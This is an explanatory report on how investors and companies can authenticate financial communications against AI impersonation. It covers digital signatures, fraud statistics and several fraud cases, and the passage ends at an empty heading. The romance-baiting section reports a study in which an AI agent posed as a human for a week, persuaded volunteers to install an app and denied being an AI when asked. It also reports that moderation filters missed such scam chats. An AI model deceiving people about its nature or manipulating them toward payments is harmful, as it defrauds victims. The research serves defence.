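# Authenticating genuine financial communications against AI impersonation

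## What it means to authenticate a financial communication

Authenticating a financial communication means establishing that a call, video, email or document really comes from the person or firm it names, and that nobody has changed it on the way. Banks were comparing handwritten signatures on cheques long before computers. Generative AI has made authentication harder because it can easily imitate a familiar voice, a face on a screen or a fluent letter, all of which used to be difficult to copy. Fraudsters use it to pose as brokers, investment advisers, fund managers and company executives, whose word can lead people to move money, and as regulators and their staff. The two main technical proposals are to mark AI-made content with a label or hidden signal and to sign genuine content with a digital signature. People still rely heavily on older checks, such as looking a firm up on an official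 register or ringing back on a known number.

Suppose a client of an investment firm takes a video call one afternoon. The face and voice belong to her adviser of six years. He tells her that a bond fund closes to new money at five o'clock and asks her to move £20,000 to an account number he reads out. She needs to know four things:

- Did AI make what she is seeing and hearing?
- Who is actually on the other end?
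- Has anyone altered the content since it left its source?
- Is the sender authorised to offer this investment, and honest about it?

Most people would fold all of this into "is it real?", and that is a mistake, because the answers come apart.

A financial communication can use AI without being fraudulent. An adviser who speaks no Polish might send her Polish clients a video market update in which software has cloned her voice and adjusted her lips to match a translation. The video is a deepfake by any ordinary definition, since she seems to say words she never spoke, but it harms nobody.

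Fraud can also work without AI. A scammer with a telephone, a script and a false name can pose as staff of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. The FCA has warned of such impostors and says some of them offer to help victims of investment scams recover their lost money. Its helpline received 4,465 reports of these bogus calls and emails in the first half of 2025, and 480 people sent money, according to RegTech Analyst's *FCA warns of rise in fake regulator scams*.

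Alteration is a separate problem. If a criminal intercepts a real supplier's invoice and changes only the bank details, the resulting document is almost entirely genuine.

Knowing who someone is also doesn't establish that they are honest. Relatives, friends and carers stole £51 million from pensioners, according to City of London Police's *Trusted family members, friends, and carers stole £51 million from pensioners*, and those victims knew who they were dealing with. A dishonest adviser can put a valid signature on every page of a fraudulent offer. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's study of these technologies, makes the same point about signed media. A valid record of origin does not prove that the content is true, and how much to believe it depends on how much one trusts the signer.

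### Hashes, keys and signatures

Digital signatures deal with who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. They rest on two pieces of mathematics.

A hash function turns a file into a short string of fixed length. The common hash function SHA-256 returns 256 bits whether the input is a one-line email or a two-hour video. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

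A key pair is two linked numbers, or sets of numbers, that software generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Working back from the public key to the private key would take an impractical amount of computation.

To sign a message, the sender's software computes the message's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature, which is sent with the message. The recipient's software hashes the message it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash. Anyone can do this check because it requires no secret, whereas signing requires the private key.

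Small numbers make this possible to follow by hand. Take an instruction to pay account 40718265. As a toy hash, multiply each digit by its position and add the results:

(4×1) + (0×2) + (7×3) + (1×4) + (8×5) + (2×6) + (6×7) + (5×8) = 163

This example uses a miniature version of RSA, a signature method from 1977. The firm's public key is the pair 187 and 3, and its private key is 107. To sign the account number, the firm takes its toy hash, 163, raises it to the power 107 and divides by 187. The remainder, 37, is the signature. The client's software receives the account number and the signature. It cubes 37 to get 50,653, divides by 187 and finds a remainder of 163. It then runs the toy hash on the account number, also gets 163, and accepts the signature.

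If a fraudster changes one digit so that the instruction reads 40718365, its toy hash becomes 169. The signature still works out to 163, so the check fails. To pass the check, the fraudster would need a signature that works out to 169, and calculating one requires the private key.

The toy system has two serious weaknesses, which show what real systems need. Since 187 is 11 × 17, anyone who finds those factors can calculate the private key. A standard RSA key uses a number of more than 600 digits, which nobody has a practical way to factor. It is also easy to find account numbers with the same toy hash. Account 21718265 also gives 163, so a fraudster who could open that account could reuse the firm's signature unchanged. A proper hash function is designed to prevent this.

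When a signature check fails, the client learns only that the message and the signature do not match. She cannot tell from the check which part was altered, or whether the cause was fraud or a corrupted download. A fraudster can also delete the signature and send the message without one, which is easier than forging it. This fails only if the client knows that her firm signs every message and treats unsigned ones as suspect.

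### Whose key is it?

Anyone, including a fraudster, can generate a key pair in a moment, and a message signed with the fraudster's private key will pass verification with the fraudster's public key. So the client has to know that the public key she is using belongs to her adviser's firm.

A certificate supplies that link. It is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a given public key belongs to a given person or organisation. The issuer is supposed to have checked this before signing. To check the certificate, the client's software needs the issuer's public key, which a second issuer may have certified. The chain ends at a trust list, the set of issuers or signers that the checking tool accepts without further proof. Browsers and operating systems ship with such lists.

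Authentication can fail even when the mathematics is sound. An issuer may do a poor job of checking a signer's identity. A thief may steal a private key, and the thief's signatures will pass until the issuer revokes the certificate and the checking tool receives that update. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that operators regularly update their lists of trusted signers in response to incidents. Two tools with different trust lists can also give different results for the same file, with one accepting the signer and the other reporting it as unknown.

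What the issuer certified matters as much as whether it checked. The padlock in a browser rests on a certificate for a web address. A clone firm, a fraudulent operation that copies the name, registration number or website of a genuine authorised firm, can register a lookalike address and obtain a valid certificate for it. The padlock is then accurate about the address, but it doesn't show an investor that the broker is honest. The same cautions apply to the manifest, the signed record of a file's origin and edits under the industry standard C2PA, because it is made of the same parts (hash, signature, certificate and trust list).

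### Detecting fakes, authenticating the genuine

Detection software examines a recording and estimates how likely it is that AI produced it. Its great advantage is that it needs no one's cooperation, but it addresses only whether AI was involved, and it makes mistakes in both directions. As a hypothetical example, if a detector catches 95% of deepfake calls and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, and one call in a thousand is a deepfake, then over a thousand calls it will usually flag the deepfake along with about fifty genuine calls. Few people would keep heeding such an alarm. The FBI, in its figures for 2025, also describes AI-made content as increasingly difficult to detect. As honest firms take up AI dubbing and drafting, even a correct finding that AI made something will become weaker evidence of fraud.

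To authenticate a financial communication, the genuine sender does something in advance that an impostor cannot copy, such as signing it, and the recipient checks for it. A sound signature check produces almost no false alarms on intact messages, but it cannot show whether an unsigned message is genuine, and most honest communication today is unsigned. Live video calls are especially hard to sign because there is no finished file when the adviser starts talking.

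Attackers can undermine either approach by confusing the people who rely on it. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content appear synthetic and synthetic content appear authentic. A criminal would benefit, for example, if customers dismissed a bank's real fraud warning as a deepfake.

Whatever the technique, its effectiveness depends heavily on who or what acts on the result. Many protections show the recipient a verification signal, which is evidence of who is communicating, such as a badge, a padlock or a caller's name on a phone screen. These human-read checks work only if the recipient notices the signal, understands it and acts on it, and they can do harm when the signal is easy to fake. The City of London Police, the UK's lead force on fraud, advise people not to trust the caller ID display because it is "not proof of ID". They also recommend an out-of-band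 check, which means confirming the request through a channel the caller does not control, such as the number on the back of a bank card.

A machine-enforced check removes the recipient's judgement from the process. In the worked example, the client's software might show a red cross beside account 40718365, and she might pay anyway because the adviser's voice is telling her the system is faulty. If her bank's system refused any payment instruction whose signature failed, the payment would not go through. However, a machine also blocks honest payments when something breaks, and it can enforce only rules that someone has written down. It is hard to write a rule for whether an investment is sensible.

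### How much of this fraud there is

The best-known figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall. It was the first edition with a section on AI (Infosecurity Magazine, *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*), so it gives no earlier total for comparison.

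| Type of complaint, 2025 | All complaints | AI-related | All losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8.65bn | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3.05bn | $30m | 1.0% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20.88bn | $893m | 4.3% |

Business email compromise is the FBI's term for scams that hijack or imitate a company's communications to redirect a payment. Investment complaints account for about 71% of the AI-related losses. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and bore 39% of the losses. The listed crime types add up to 13,496 AI-related complaints and roughly $799 million in losses, leaving some 8,900 complaints and $95 million in losses without a listed type.

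The "AI Related" label is very loose, since it applies to any complaint that refers to AI. A complaint that mentions a website's promise of AI-powered trading counts even if the fraudsters used no AI. Someone who wired money after hearing a flawless voice clone has no reason to mention AI if she still believes she spoke to a person, so more convincing fakes are less likely to be counted. The largest omission is probably scam messages written by chatbots, because a well-written text gives the victim no sign that AI was involved.

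The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment losses shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be right, but the gap does not show it, because the numbers would look the same if most investment scammers had used no AI.

British figures have similar problems, and the average loss is also easy to misread. In November 2026 the FCA reported that investment fraud reports mentioning suspected AI had risen from 193 in 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26. It also reported that investment fraud victims lost an average of £28,188 in 2025/26, but that average covers investment fraud victims generally, not just victims of AI scams. Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise* reprints the release.

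The City of London Police, whose reporting service supplied the counts, also give 193 and 956, but describe them as reports in which victims identified AI as a factor. Investment fraud made up the largest proportion, so by this description the figures include other kinds of fraud too. The police put the associated losses at £1.2 million, rising to £9.6 million in 2025/26. That is about £10,000 a report in 2025/26, roughly a third of the FCA's average.

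Some of the fivefold rise is surely real. Some of it may reflect publicity, because people who have read about deepfakes are more likely to suspect one. The FCA (2026) found that a third of UK adults believe they saw an AI-made investment promotion in the past year. The reporting system also changed in December 2025, partway through the later year, when Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud as the national service. Investment fraud reports of every kind rose 31% in calendar 2025, to 34,673, with losses of £879.8 million, according to City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026). The police say that an increase in fraud is not the only reason for the rise. The 956 reports would be less than 3% of that 34,673 even if all of them concerned investments.

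## How AI impersonation takes money from investors

Investment fraud by impersonation tends to follow the same sequence whether or not the fraudsters use AI. A victim sees an advert or a fake news article and follows a link into a private messaging group. An "analyst", or the analyst's "assistant", talks to her there for days or weeks and then steers her to a trading platform where her money appears to grow. When she tries to withdraw it, the platform demands fees. Later, someone claiming to be a regulator or a recovery agent offers to get her money back and charges her again.

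All of these steps predate generative AI, which makes some of them much cheaper and more convincing but barely changes others. The public record of a case often doesn't make clear how much AI the fraudsters used.

### The advert

In June 2026, posts on X carried AI-generated images of Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, fighting Nigel Farage, the leader of the Reform UK party, on a television news set. One showed Farage kicking Bailey on the ground, and another showed Farage pulling a gun on him. According to Cyber Daily's *Bank of England warns of AI deepfake scams featuring Nigel Farage* (2026), the posts linked to an article promoting a trading scheme that would supposedly turn £250 into £1 million in 11 weeks, which would require the money to double about every six and a half days.

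The Bank reported the material to X. Bailey said that fake adverts impersonating the Bank and other central banks were "on the rise" and urged people to report them, according to IBTimes UK's *Nigel Farage Slams Deepfake X Ads*. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Used in Investment Scams Targeting UK Public* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, also links the images to fraudulent investment schemes. By October, Bailey was calling on social media companies to take more responsibility for online fraud, according to Koopman's *Bailey demands crackdown on 'downright criminal' social media fraud* (2026). This case clearly involved AI, but it is much less clear how many people went on to pay.

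Fake news pages with a celebrity's photograph and an invented quotation circulated for years before this. With AI, fraudsters can also invent scenes, replace still pictures with talking video, and quickly produce a new version when a platform removes the old one. The picture of the fight did not have to fool many people for long, because it only had to get them to click.

A viewer can't ask an advert for proof of identity, but she could look for the story on the Bank's own website. A simpler protection is to know that central bank governors do not promote trading schemes, so an advert that shows one doing so is fake even if the video is flawless.

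### The group chat

On 22 December 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sued seven companies over a fraud that it says took at least $14 million from US investors between January 2024 and January 2025. Some adverts for the scheme showed deepfake videos of well-known financial professionals, Finance Magnates reported from the SEC's complaint. The adverts led to WhatsApp groups in which fraudsters posed as financial professionals to win members' trust, according to The Block's *SEC charges $14 million crypto investment scam targeting social media users*. The leaders of these "investment clubs" then sent members to fake cryptocurrency platforms. All seven companies are defunct, and the SEC's claims are allegations in a civil case.

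The clubs also promised profits from AI-generated trading signals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fake Crypto Platforms, WhatsApp Clubs Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2025). That promise doesn't show that the fraudsters used AI themselves. In October 2026, the SEC alleged that two similar schemes took at least $15.3 million from retail investors, using AI trading bots, fake regulatory documents and online relationships as lures, according to IBTimes UK's *Fake SEC Credentials and AI Trading Bots Allegedly Tricked Investors* (2026).

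The group adds a crowd of apparently satisfied investors to the advert. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warns in *Be Alert to Signs of Imposter Investment Scams* (2026) that the other members posting screenshots of their gains may be accomplices. This used to take several people. A chatbot could now play all of these investors, and it is reasonable to suspect this of any large group, but it's hard to find a case where someone has shown it.

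### The Ostin share scheme

The most detailed record of stolen professional identities in group chats comes from the alleged manipulation of stock in Ostin Technology Group, a small Nasdaq-listed display-screen maker based in Nanjing. The scheme was a pump-and-dump, in which insiders acquire shares cheaply, promote them until the price rises sharply, and then sell to the people they persuaded to buy.

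According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025), fifteen investors obtained almost 80 million Ostin shares for $5 million, or 6.25 cents each, which gave them about three quarters of the company's main class of shares. Meanwhile, promoters used social media to recruit members of the public into WhatsApp groups, where the promoters impersonated real investment advisers and promised returns of 80% to 150% within weeks. They pressed members to post screenshots proving they had bought shares, and removed anyone who refused or raised doubts. The share price rose from 80 cents on 14 April 2025 to $9.40 on 26 June, then closed at 55 cents that day.

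Prosecutors put the conspirators' proceeds, and the investors' losses, at more than $110 million. Headlines such as InvestmentNews' *Shareholders accuse Ostin Technology of deepfake-driven $950M pump-and-dump scheme* (2026) instead use the $950 million fall in Ostin's market value on 26 June. A good part of that fall was probably a paper loss on shares that the conspirators had been given but had not yet sold.

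Seven investors sued Ostin and nine of its officers and directors in New York on 16 February 2026. Their *Shareholder Class Action Complaint* (2026) draws partly on information from more than 235 victims. The plaintiffs allege that promoters impersonated real advisers at registered firms, using their names, photographs and credentials but different contact details. One group used the name of Karen Finerman, a CNBC personality. Several victims reported that the "advisers" first recommended legitimate shares that made small profits, then recommended Ostin. The promoters also circulated a 20-page report supporting a false rumour that a large screen manufacturer was about to buy the company. When the price collapsed, many group members still held their shares because they had been told to wait until 4 July. The seven plaintiffs' losses range from about $10,000 to more than $820,000.

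The evidence that AI played a part is weaker than the coverage suggests. The shareholders allege that people who clicked on Instagram and Facebook adverts saw deepfake videos of, among others, the Goldman Sachs strategist David Kostin, Elon Musk and the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Caixin Global's *A U.S.-Listed Chinese Microcap Sat at the Center of a $110 Million* (2026) attributes a similar account to US prosecutors but names different people, including the investors Bill Ackman and Kevin O'Leary. Prosecutors charge impersonation, but neither the indictment nor the accompanying press release, the US Department of Justice's *Co-CEO of Chinese Publicly Traded Technology Company and Financial Advisor Indicted*, mentions AI or deepfakes. The deepfake claims come from the civil suit and are quite plausible, since the plaintiffs spoke to so many victims, but no court has tested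 them.

No court has tested the criminal charges either. Prosecutors charged Lai Kui Sen, Ostin's co-chief executive, and Yan Zhao, who presented himself as a financial adviser, with securities fraud, wire fraud and conspiracy. Both are presumed innocent. The US Department of Justice had seized nearly $10 million by the time it announced the case. Its case page, *United States v. Yan Zhao and Lai Kui Sen*, last updated in September 2025, lists the case as pending.

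A member of one of these groups who looked up the adviser would have found a real person with a real registration, because the promoters had copied a real adviser's identity. Calling the adviser's firm on a number from its own website and asking whether he ran a WhatsApp group would very probably have exposed the impersonation. Checks on the payment would not have helped, because the victims bought genuine shares in a listed company through ordinary brokers, so there was no fake platform or suspicious account for a bank to spot. The shareholders name Hargreaves Lansdown, Trading 212 and AJ Bell among the platforms where Ostin became one of the most-traded stocks.

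The brokers who sold the conspirators' shares asked for proof. According to the indictment, a broker in New Jersey wanted someone from Ostin's management to confirm that two new clients were really shareholders, and Sen emailed to say they were. Prosecutors marked several errors in his broken English, a classic warning sign, but the firm opened one account that day and the other three days later. The broker later asked whether the two men were affiliated with the company, and Sen wrote that they were not. If the charges are right, the executive named in these emails really sent them, so digital signatures on them would have passed every check.

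In a separate US Department of Justice case, prosecutors allege that the fraudsters created two sham advisory firms, Bluesky Eagle and Wisdom Capital, which had filed false investment adviser forms with the SEC. Conspirators using invented adviser identities connected to these firms promised returns of 300% to 500% in WhatsApp chats, while as much as $211 million of the shares they were promoting was sold through foreign brokerage accounts. The share price fell by about 88% on 17 April 2024.

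### The conversation

Talking to the target, often every day for weeks, has been the most labour-intensive part of these scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines how far language models are taking over this work in romance-baiting, in which a fraudster befriends or courts someone by text message before leading them to a fake cryptocurrency platform. The scam ends in the same way as the stock-tip group, though it begins differently.

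Researchers interviewed 145 insiders of scam operations in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Most were low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff used scripts to make first contact with victims and build their trust. When a victim was ready to invest, senior specialists took over.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this later period reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish the tone of messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. At least three quarters described synthetic faces or voices, including short video calls with a swapped face to "verify" the persona. A victim who asked to see the person she was talking to might well have been shown a fake face. Nobody described a fully automated scam. Insiders said this was because forced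 labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models.

This direct testimony is much better evidence than inference from the style of a message. But the researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so 34 out of 34 means that the practice was common where these people worked. We can't use it to estimate a share for the whole industry.

The researchers then ran an experiment to test whether a language model could do the trust-building by itself. They recruited volunteers mainly from a university community and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, by text only, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person, and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI agent built mostly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and partly on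 OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks, though the researchers kept the chats platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform.

Of the 32 people who started the study, 22 finished. The AI persuaded ten of the 22 (46%) to install its app, and the human partners persuaded four (18%). The volunteers also gave the AI higher overall trust scores. If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust and felt connection, while its lead on reliability was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.076). Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one said spending time with it was "almost addictive".

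The difference between ten installs and four is small, and whether it could be chance depends on how many volunteers installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact paired test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If none of them did, it gives about 0.18, which most researchers would treat as inconclusive. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, which may explain some of the gap. The human partners were university employees who had six hours' training and took part as part of their normal duties. Gressel and colleagues accept that their results probably understate what a real syndicate can do, since real operators have months of practice and work under threat. The study also measured only whether volunteers would install an app, which is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

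Other features of the study make it likely to understate the danger. The volunteers were probably more comfortable online than a typical victim. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and several stronger generations have followed. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can keep up a friendship for a week without being found out, but it only weakly supports the claim that an AI does this better than a professional fraudster.

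After the seven days, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, which can explain why people felt they had known all along but not why so many picked correctly, since blind guessing would be right only half the time. The volunteers must have noticed real clues and explained them away. One had asked her partner whether he was using AI and accepted his answer that he was typing between work projects.

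Asking a contact outright whether they are an AI is no protection. The researchers put five versions of the question to three models instructed to play the human persona, 20 times each, and none admitted to being an AI. They suggest that users set their partner a task that people do better than models, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. This seems unlikely to work for long, because models keep improving at such tasks. It also wouldn't show an investor whether her contact works for the firm he names, and the compounds are full of people who would pass.

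Automatic filters did no better. The team used a language model to generate 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations, had experts review a sample, and tested three widely used moderation tools on them. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of comparison conversations about tax scams but only 2.0% of the romance-baiting ones. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8%, but every flag was for something innocuous, such as a fond remark about awkwardness that it classified as harassment. At this stage of the fraud the messages are just kind, so no single message contains anything a filter would flag.

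### When the investor checks the adviser

Fraudsters prepare for targets who check credentials. FINRA describes websites that they build around the name and public details of a real registered professional, and reports that they forge from BrokerCheck, its register of brokers and firms. The forged reports keep the professional's real name and registration number but attach them to an unregistered company. Some fraudsters instead send a link to the genuine BrokerCheck profile and pose as the person in it, which works because the copied number leads to a real record. Others send certificates supposedly issued by FINRA or the SEC. Neither body issues certificates to firms or professionals, so any such certificate is fake.

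Fraudsters could falsify documents without AI, but AI makes the forgeries more polished. FINRA still advises investors to look for typos and awkward phrasing, but it also warns that many fraudsters now use AI-generated content and professional web design, so a page without errors is not necessarily genuine. Its stronger advice is to call the firm at the number in its Form CRS, a short client summary that US firms must publish, and ask to speak to the named professional, who can expose a forged report.

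Many people will type the name into a search engine instead, which can mislead them, as a 2026 case shows. Daejon Love allegedly pretended to be a wealthy investor and a player for the San Francisco 49ers American football team, while Taylor Chan allegedly posed as his financial adviser. Cohen (2026) reported in *How AI search aided scam from phony NFL player, fake financial advisor* that at least 26 women lost more than $1.3 million. Authorities arrested both in August 2026 on wire fraud and conspiracy charges. An FBI agent stated in an affidavit that, because of Love's false social media posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player". Investigators got such results themselves in January 2026.

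The search tools repeated the invented footballer identity, but Cohen gives no example of one presenting Chan as a genuine adviser. Still, the two lies made each other more believable, since a rich athlete might well have someone to manage his money. Investigators also found that Love had bought from companies that sell followers, likes and views. Michael Barrasso, whose company sells tools to help advisers appear in AI search results, told Cohen that AI search is "a corroboration engine, not a verification engine". One person who posts the same story in several places can mislead an AI tool that summarises whatever the web agrees on.

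The fraud began in 2022, when few people were using AI search, so AI could have helped it only later, if at all. Cohen's report includes no victim who relied on an AI answer. The weakness matters more for the future, because Cohen cites a 2025 survey by Wealthtender, which helps advisers with their marketing, in which one in four affluent Americans started looking for an adviser on ChatGPT or Gemini rather than Google. Checking public sources would have worked here, because Chan was in neither BrokerCheck nor the SEC's adviser database, and the 49ers publish their player list.

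### The platform and the fees

Victims usually lose their money when they deposit it on a platform that the fraudsters control. AI seems to add least at this step. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a replica trading website, with its source code, cost a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The operator chooses the gains that the site displays. Early on, operators often allow a small withdrawal, which reassures the victim more than a document could because real money has arrived in her bank account.

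FINRA reports fake apps that use an established firm's name and branding with an added word such as "Pro" or "Global". Some have got into legitimate app stores. Fraudsters may also pay a distribution service to publish press releases about an app, so that the releases appear in news feeds and look like journalism. When a victim tries to withdraw a larger sum, the app blocks the withdrawal and the fraudsters demand more deposits for "taxes", "fees" or "regulatory requirements".

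An investor can test an investment platform by contacting the firm whose brand it carries, using contact details she found herself, and asking whether it holds an account in her name. Legitimate firms do not require new payments before they release a client's money, so a demand for one reveals the fraud, whoever sends it. Many people pay anyway because the fee is small compared with the balance on the screen.

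The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed expected people to keep control of the final stage. Syndicates give it to their most skilled staff because a mistake can waste weeks of work, and they consider it too important to automate. If the insiders are right, AI will mainly increase the number of victims who reach that stage.

### The supposed regulator

People who have lost money are good targets for a second fraud. A caller claiming to be from a regulator or a recovery service offers to get the money back, or to release supposedly stuck shares or funds, once the victim pays an administrative charge. The FCA's helpline figures for the first half of 2025 show how common regulator impostors are in Britain.

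FINRA's *Protecting Yourself From Regulator Imposter Scams* (2026) reports that fraudsters in the United States have used cloned voices and deepfake video to pose as FINRA executives in live phone and video calls. FINRA names no executive, victim or sum, so there is no public case to examine. The other methods it describes could have been used twenty years ago: letters with the regulator's logo, fake staff badges, signatures of officials who do not exist, and emails from unrelated addresses such as "@finra.eu".

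A live deepfake of a chief executive is harder to dismiss than a letter. Most investors do not know what FINRA's chief executive looks or sounds like, so the deepfake convinces them mainly by matching the photographs and clips they find when they search for the name. Details of the original loss may be more persuasive than the face. If the caller knows which platform the victim used and how much she paid, she may believe the investigation is official. The people most likely to know these details are the ones who robbed her, or someone who bought the details from them.

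An investor who gets a call claiming to be from a regulator can hang up and ring the regulator on a number she has looked up herself. FINRA also tells investors that it never asks them for money, guarantees an investment or requests access to their assets, so a caller who does any of these things in its name is a fraud, even if the voice is convincing.

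## How fake executives obtain payments from companies

Deceiving company staff takes fraudsters much less work than deceiving investors, whom they can spend weeks finding and winning over. An accounts clerk already trusts the chief executive, has access to far more money than most investors do, and makes payments on other people's instructions every day. The fraudster only has to impersonate the chief executive convincingly until the clerk sends the money.

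Criminals impersonated executives by phone and email years before they could clone a voice. Fox News' *Israel says con men stole millions from global companies* describes callers who posed as senior executives of European companies and ordered transfers, a tactic thought to have cost companies $1.8 billion in two years. The Algemeiner's *Fake CEO Scammers Indicted in Israel* reports a similar case, in which four people allegedly took about $10 million from five European companies, using fake email accounts and forged documents to redirect payments to a new "clearing firm". AI lets fraudsters imitate an executive's voice, and sometimes face, which matters most when the employee would otherwise notice the impostor.

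### From the first message to the transfer

The recent cases follow much the same order. Someone in the accounts department gets a message that appears to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. A voice clone or deepfake then repeats the request in a phone or video call. The fake executive refers the employee to an outside lawyer supposedly working on the deal, who confirms it and tells the employee to wire the money quickly to an account the company has never paid before.

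Confidentiality explains why the request skips the usual procedure, and it keeps the employee from mentioning the request to anyone who might recognize the fraud. It is also believable, because a company planning a real takeover does limit the news to a few people, hire outside lawyers and send large sums to unfamiliar accounts. An employee who has never worked on a takeover has little reason to find any of this odd.

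A non-disclosure agreement makes the secrecy look like a legal duty. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that fraudsters in the New York case described below sometimes sent messages through electronic signature platforms such as DocuSign. A notice from such a platform can be genuine, but it shows only that somebody with an account sent a document. Urgency helps the fraudsters because a day's delay gives the employee time to run into the real chief executive.

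An employee who doubts a request will want someone else to confirm it, so the fraudsters supply the lawyer before she looks for anyone herself. Palmer (2026), in *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks*, points out that people trust someone their boss has told them to speak to. The call feels like a second opinion, although the lawyer is part of the same gang.

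Calling a number that the supposed chief executive provided does little to verify the request, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the employee thinks there is a 10% chance that the request is fake. She looks up the law firm's number herself and asks about the deal. Assume that the firm always confirms a genuine deal and mistakenly confirms a fake one 1% of the time. If it confirms this deal, her estimate should fall from 10% to about 0.1%. If she instead calls the number she was given, she will hear yes whether the deal is real or fake, so her estimate should stay at 10%, although she will probably feel much more confident.

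The fake lawyer also handles the riskier part of the conversation. The employee may know how her chief executive talks, but she has probably never met this lawyer, so an ordinary person with a script can answer her questions at length. The cloned voice then has to be convincing only for a short call.

### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. The prosecutors allege that the three men and their co-conspirators stole more than $129 million from companies around the world by impersonating chief executives and lawyers. No court has tested the allegations, and all three men are presumed innocent.

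The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence" where news reports say AI. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to use that term for AI, so the wording does not indicate how advanced the tools were. The announcement does not identify the tools, as Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes.

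The alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). An Associated Press story, ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), adds that the group targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. The group would email an employee in the chief executive's name and arrange a phone or video call, using AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes image. The fake executive then directed the employee to someone impersonating a lawyer at a major international firm, who told the employee where to send the money.

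Prosecutors say Soall mainly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". The script was meant partly to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*.

It is less clear how much the group used AI to impersonate the lawyers. Prosecutors allege in general terms that the group used it to imitate attorneys as well as executives, and Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that AI made the men look and sound like the lawyers. Palmer thinks it is unclear from the documents whether they simply posed as lawyers over the phone. The handwritten script suggests that a person was speaking, though he could have used software to change his voice.

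ABC News lists the losses of six victims, which prosecutors identify only by industry and location:

- a financial technology company in the UK: $11,578,474
- a pet food company in Florida: $5,242,747
- a hospital system in Missouri: $4,829,580
- a mutual fund company in Massachusetts: $4,639,918
- a hospital system in California: $2,968,497
- a bank in Rhode Island: $2,684,580

Three of the six are financial businesses, so experience with moving money was evidently not enough to protect them. Together the six lost about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total and an average of $5.3 million each. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 24 companies paid. The true number could well be higher, because prosecutors tend to pick out large losses. Even so, if the group did target thousands of companies, only a few per cent are likely to have paid. Nobody has published an account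 of what stopped the rest, and many probably ignored the first email.

The total is also hard to reconcile with the FBI's figures, which put AI-related losses from business email compromise at only $30 million for 2025. If the alleged scheme's total were spread evenly over its 20 months, about $77 million would fall in that year. The money surely didn't arrive evenly, and victims outside the United States may not have complained to the FBI. Still, the comparison adds to the suspicion that the FBI doesn't label much of this fraud as AI-related.

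The accounts that received the money were in countries including the US, Spain, Portugal, Greece, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Austria, Slovakia and China, according to *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026). The group then allegedly converted the money into cryptocurrency and shared it out. Prosecutors allege that Hazan and Sheetrit laundered the proceeds, and that Hazan boasted of having laundered more than $400 million in three years. A New York court convicted Hazan of conspiracy to commit bank fraud in 2008.

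Authorities arrested Soall in Spain on 17 June 2026, Hazan in Spain on 5 August and Sheetrit in the UK on 7 September. US extradition requests for all three were pending when prosecutors announced the case. The charges include wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering, and Greig reports that each defendant faces up to 104 years in prison. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, which could not establish whether Hazan had a lawyer.

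### The Arup video meeting

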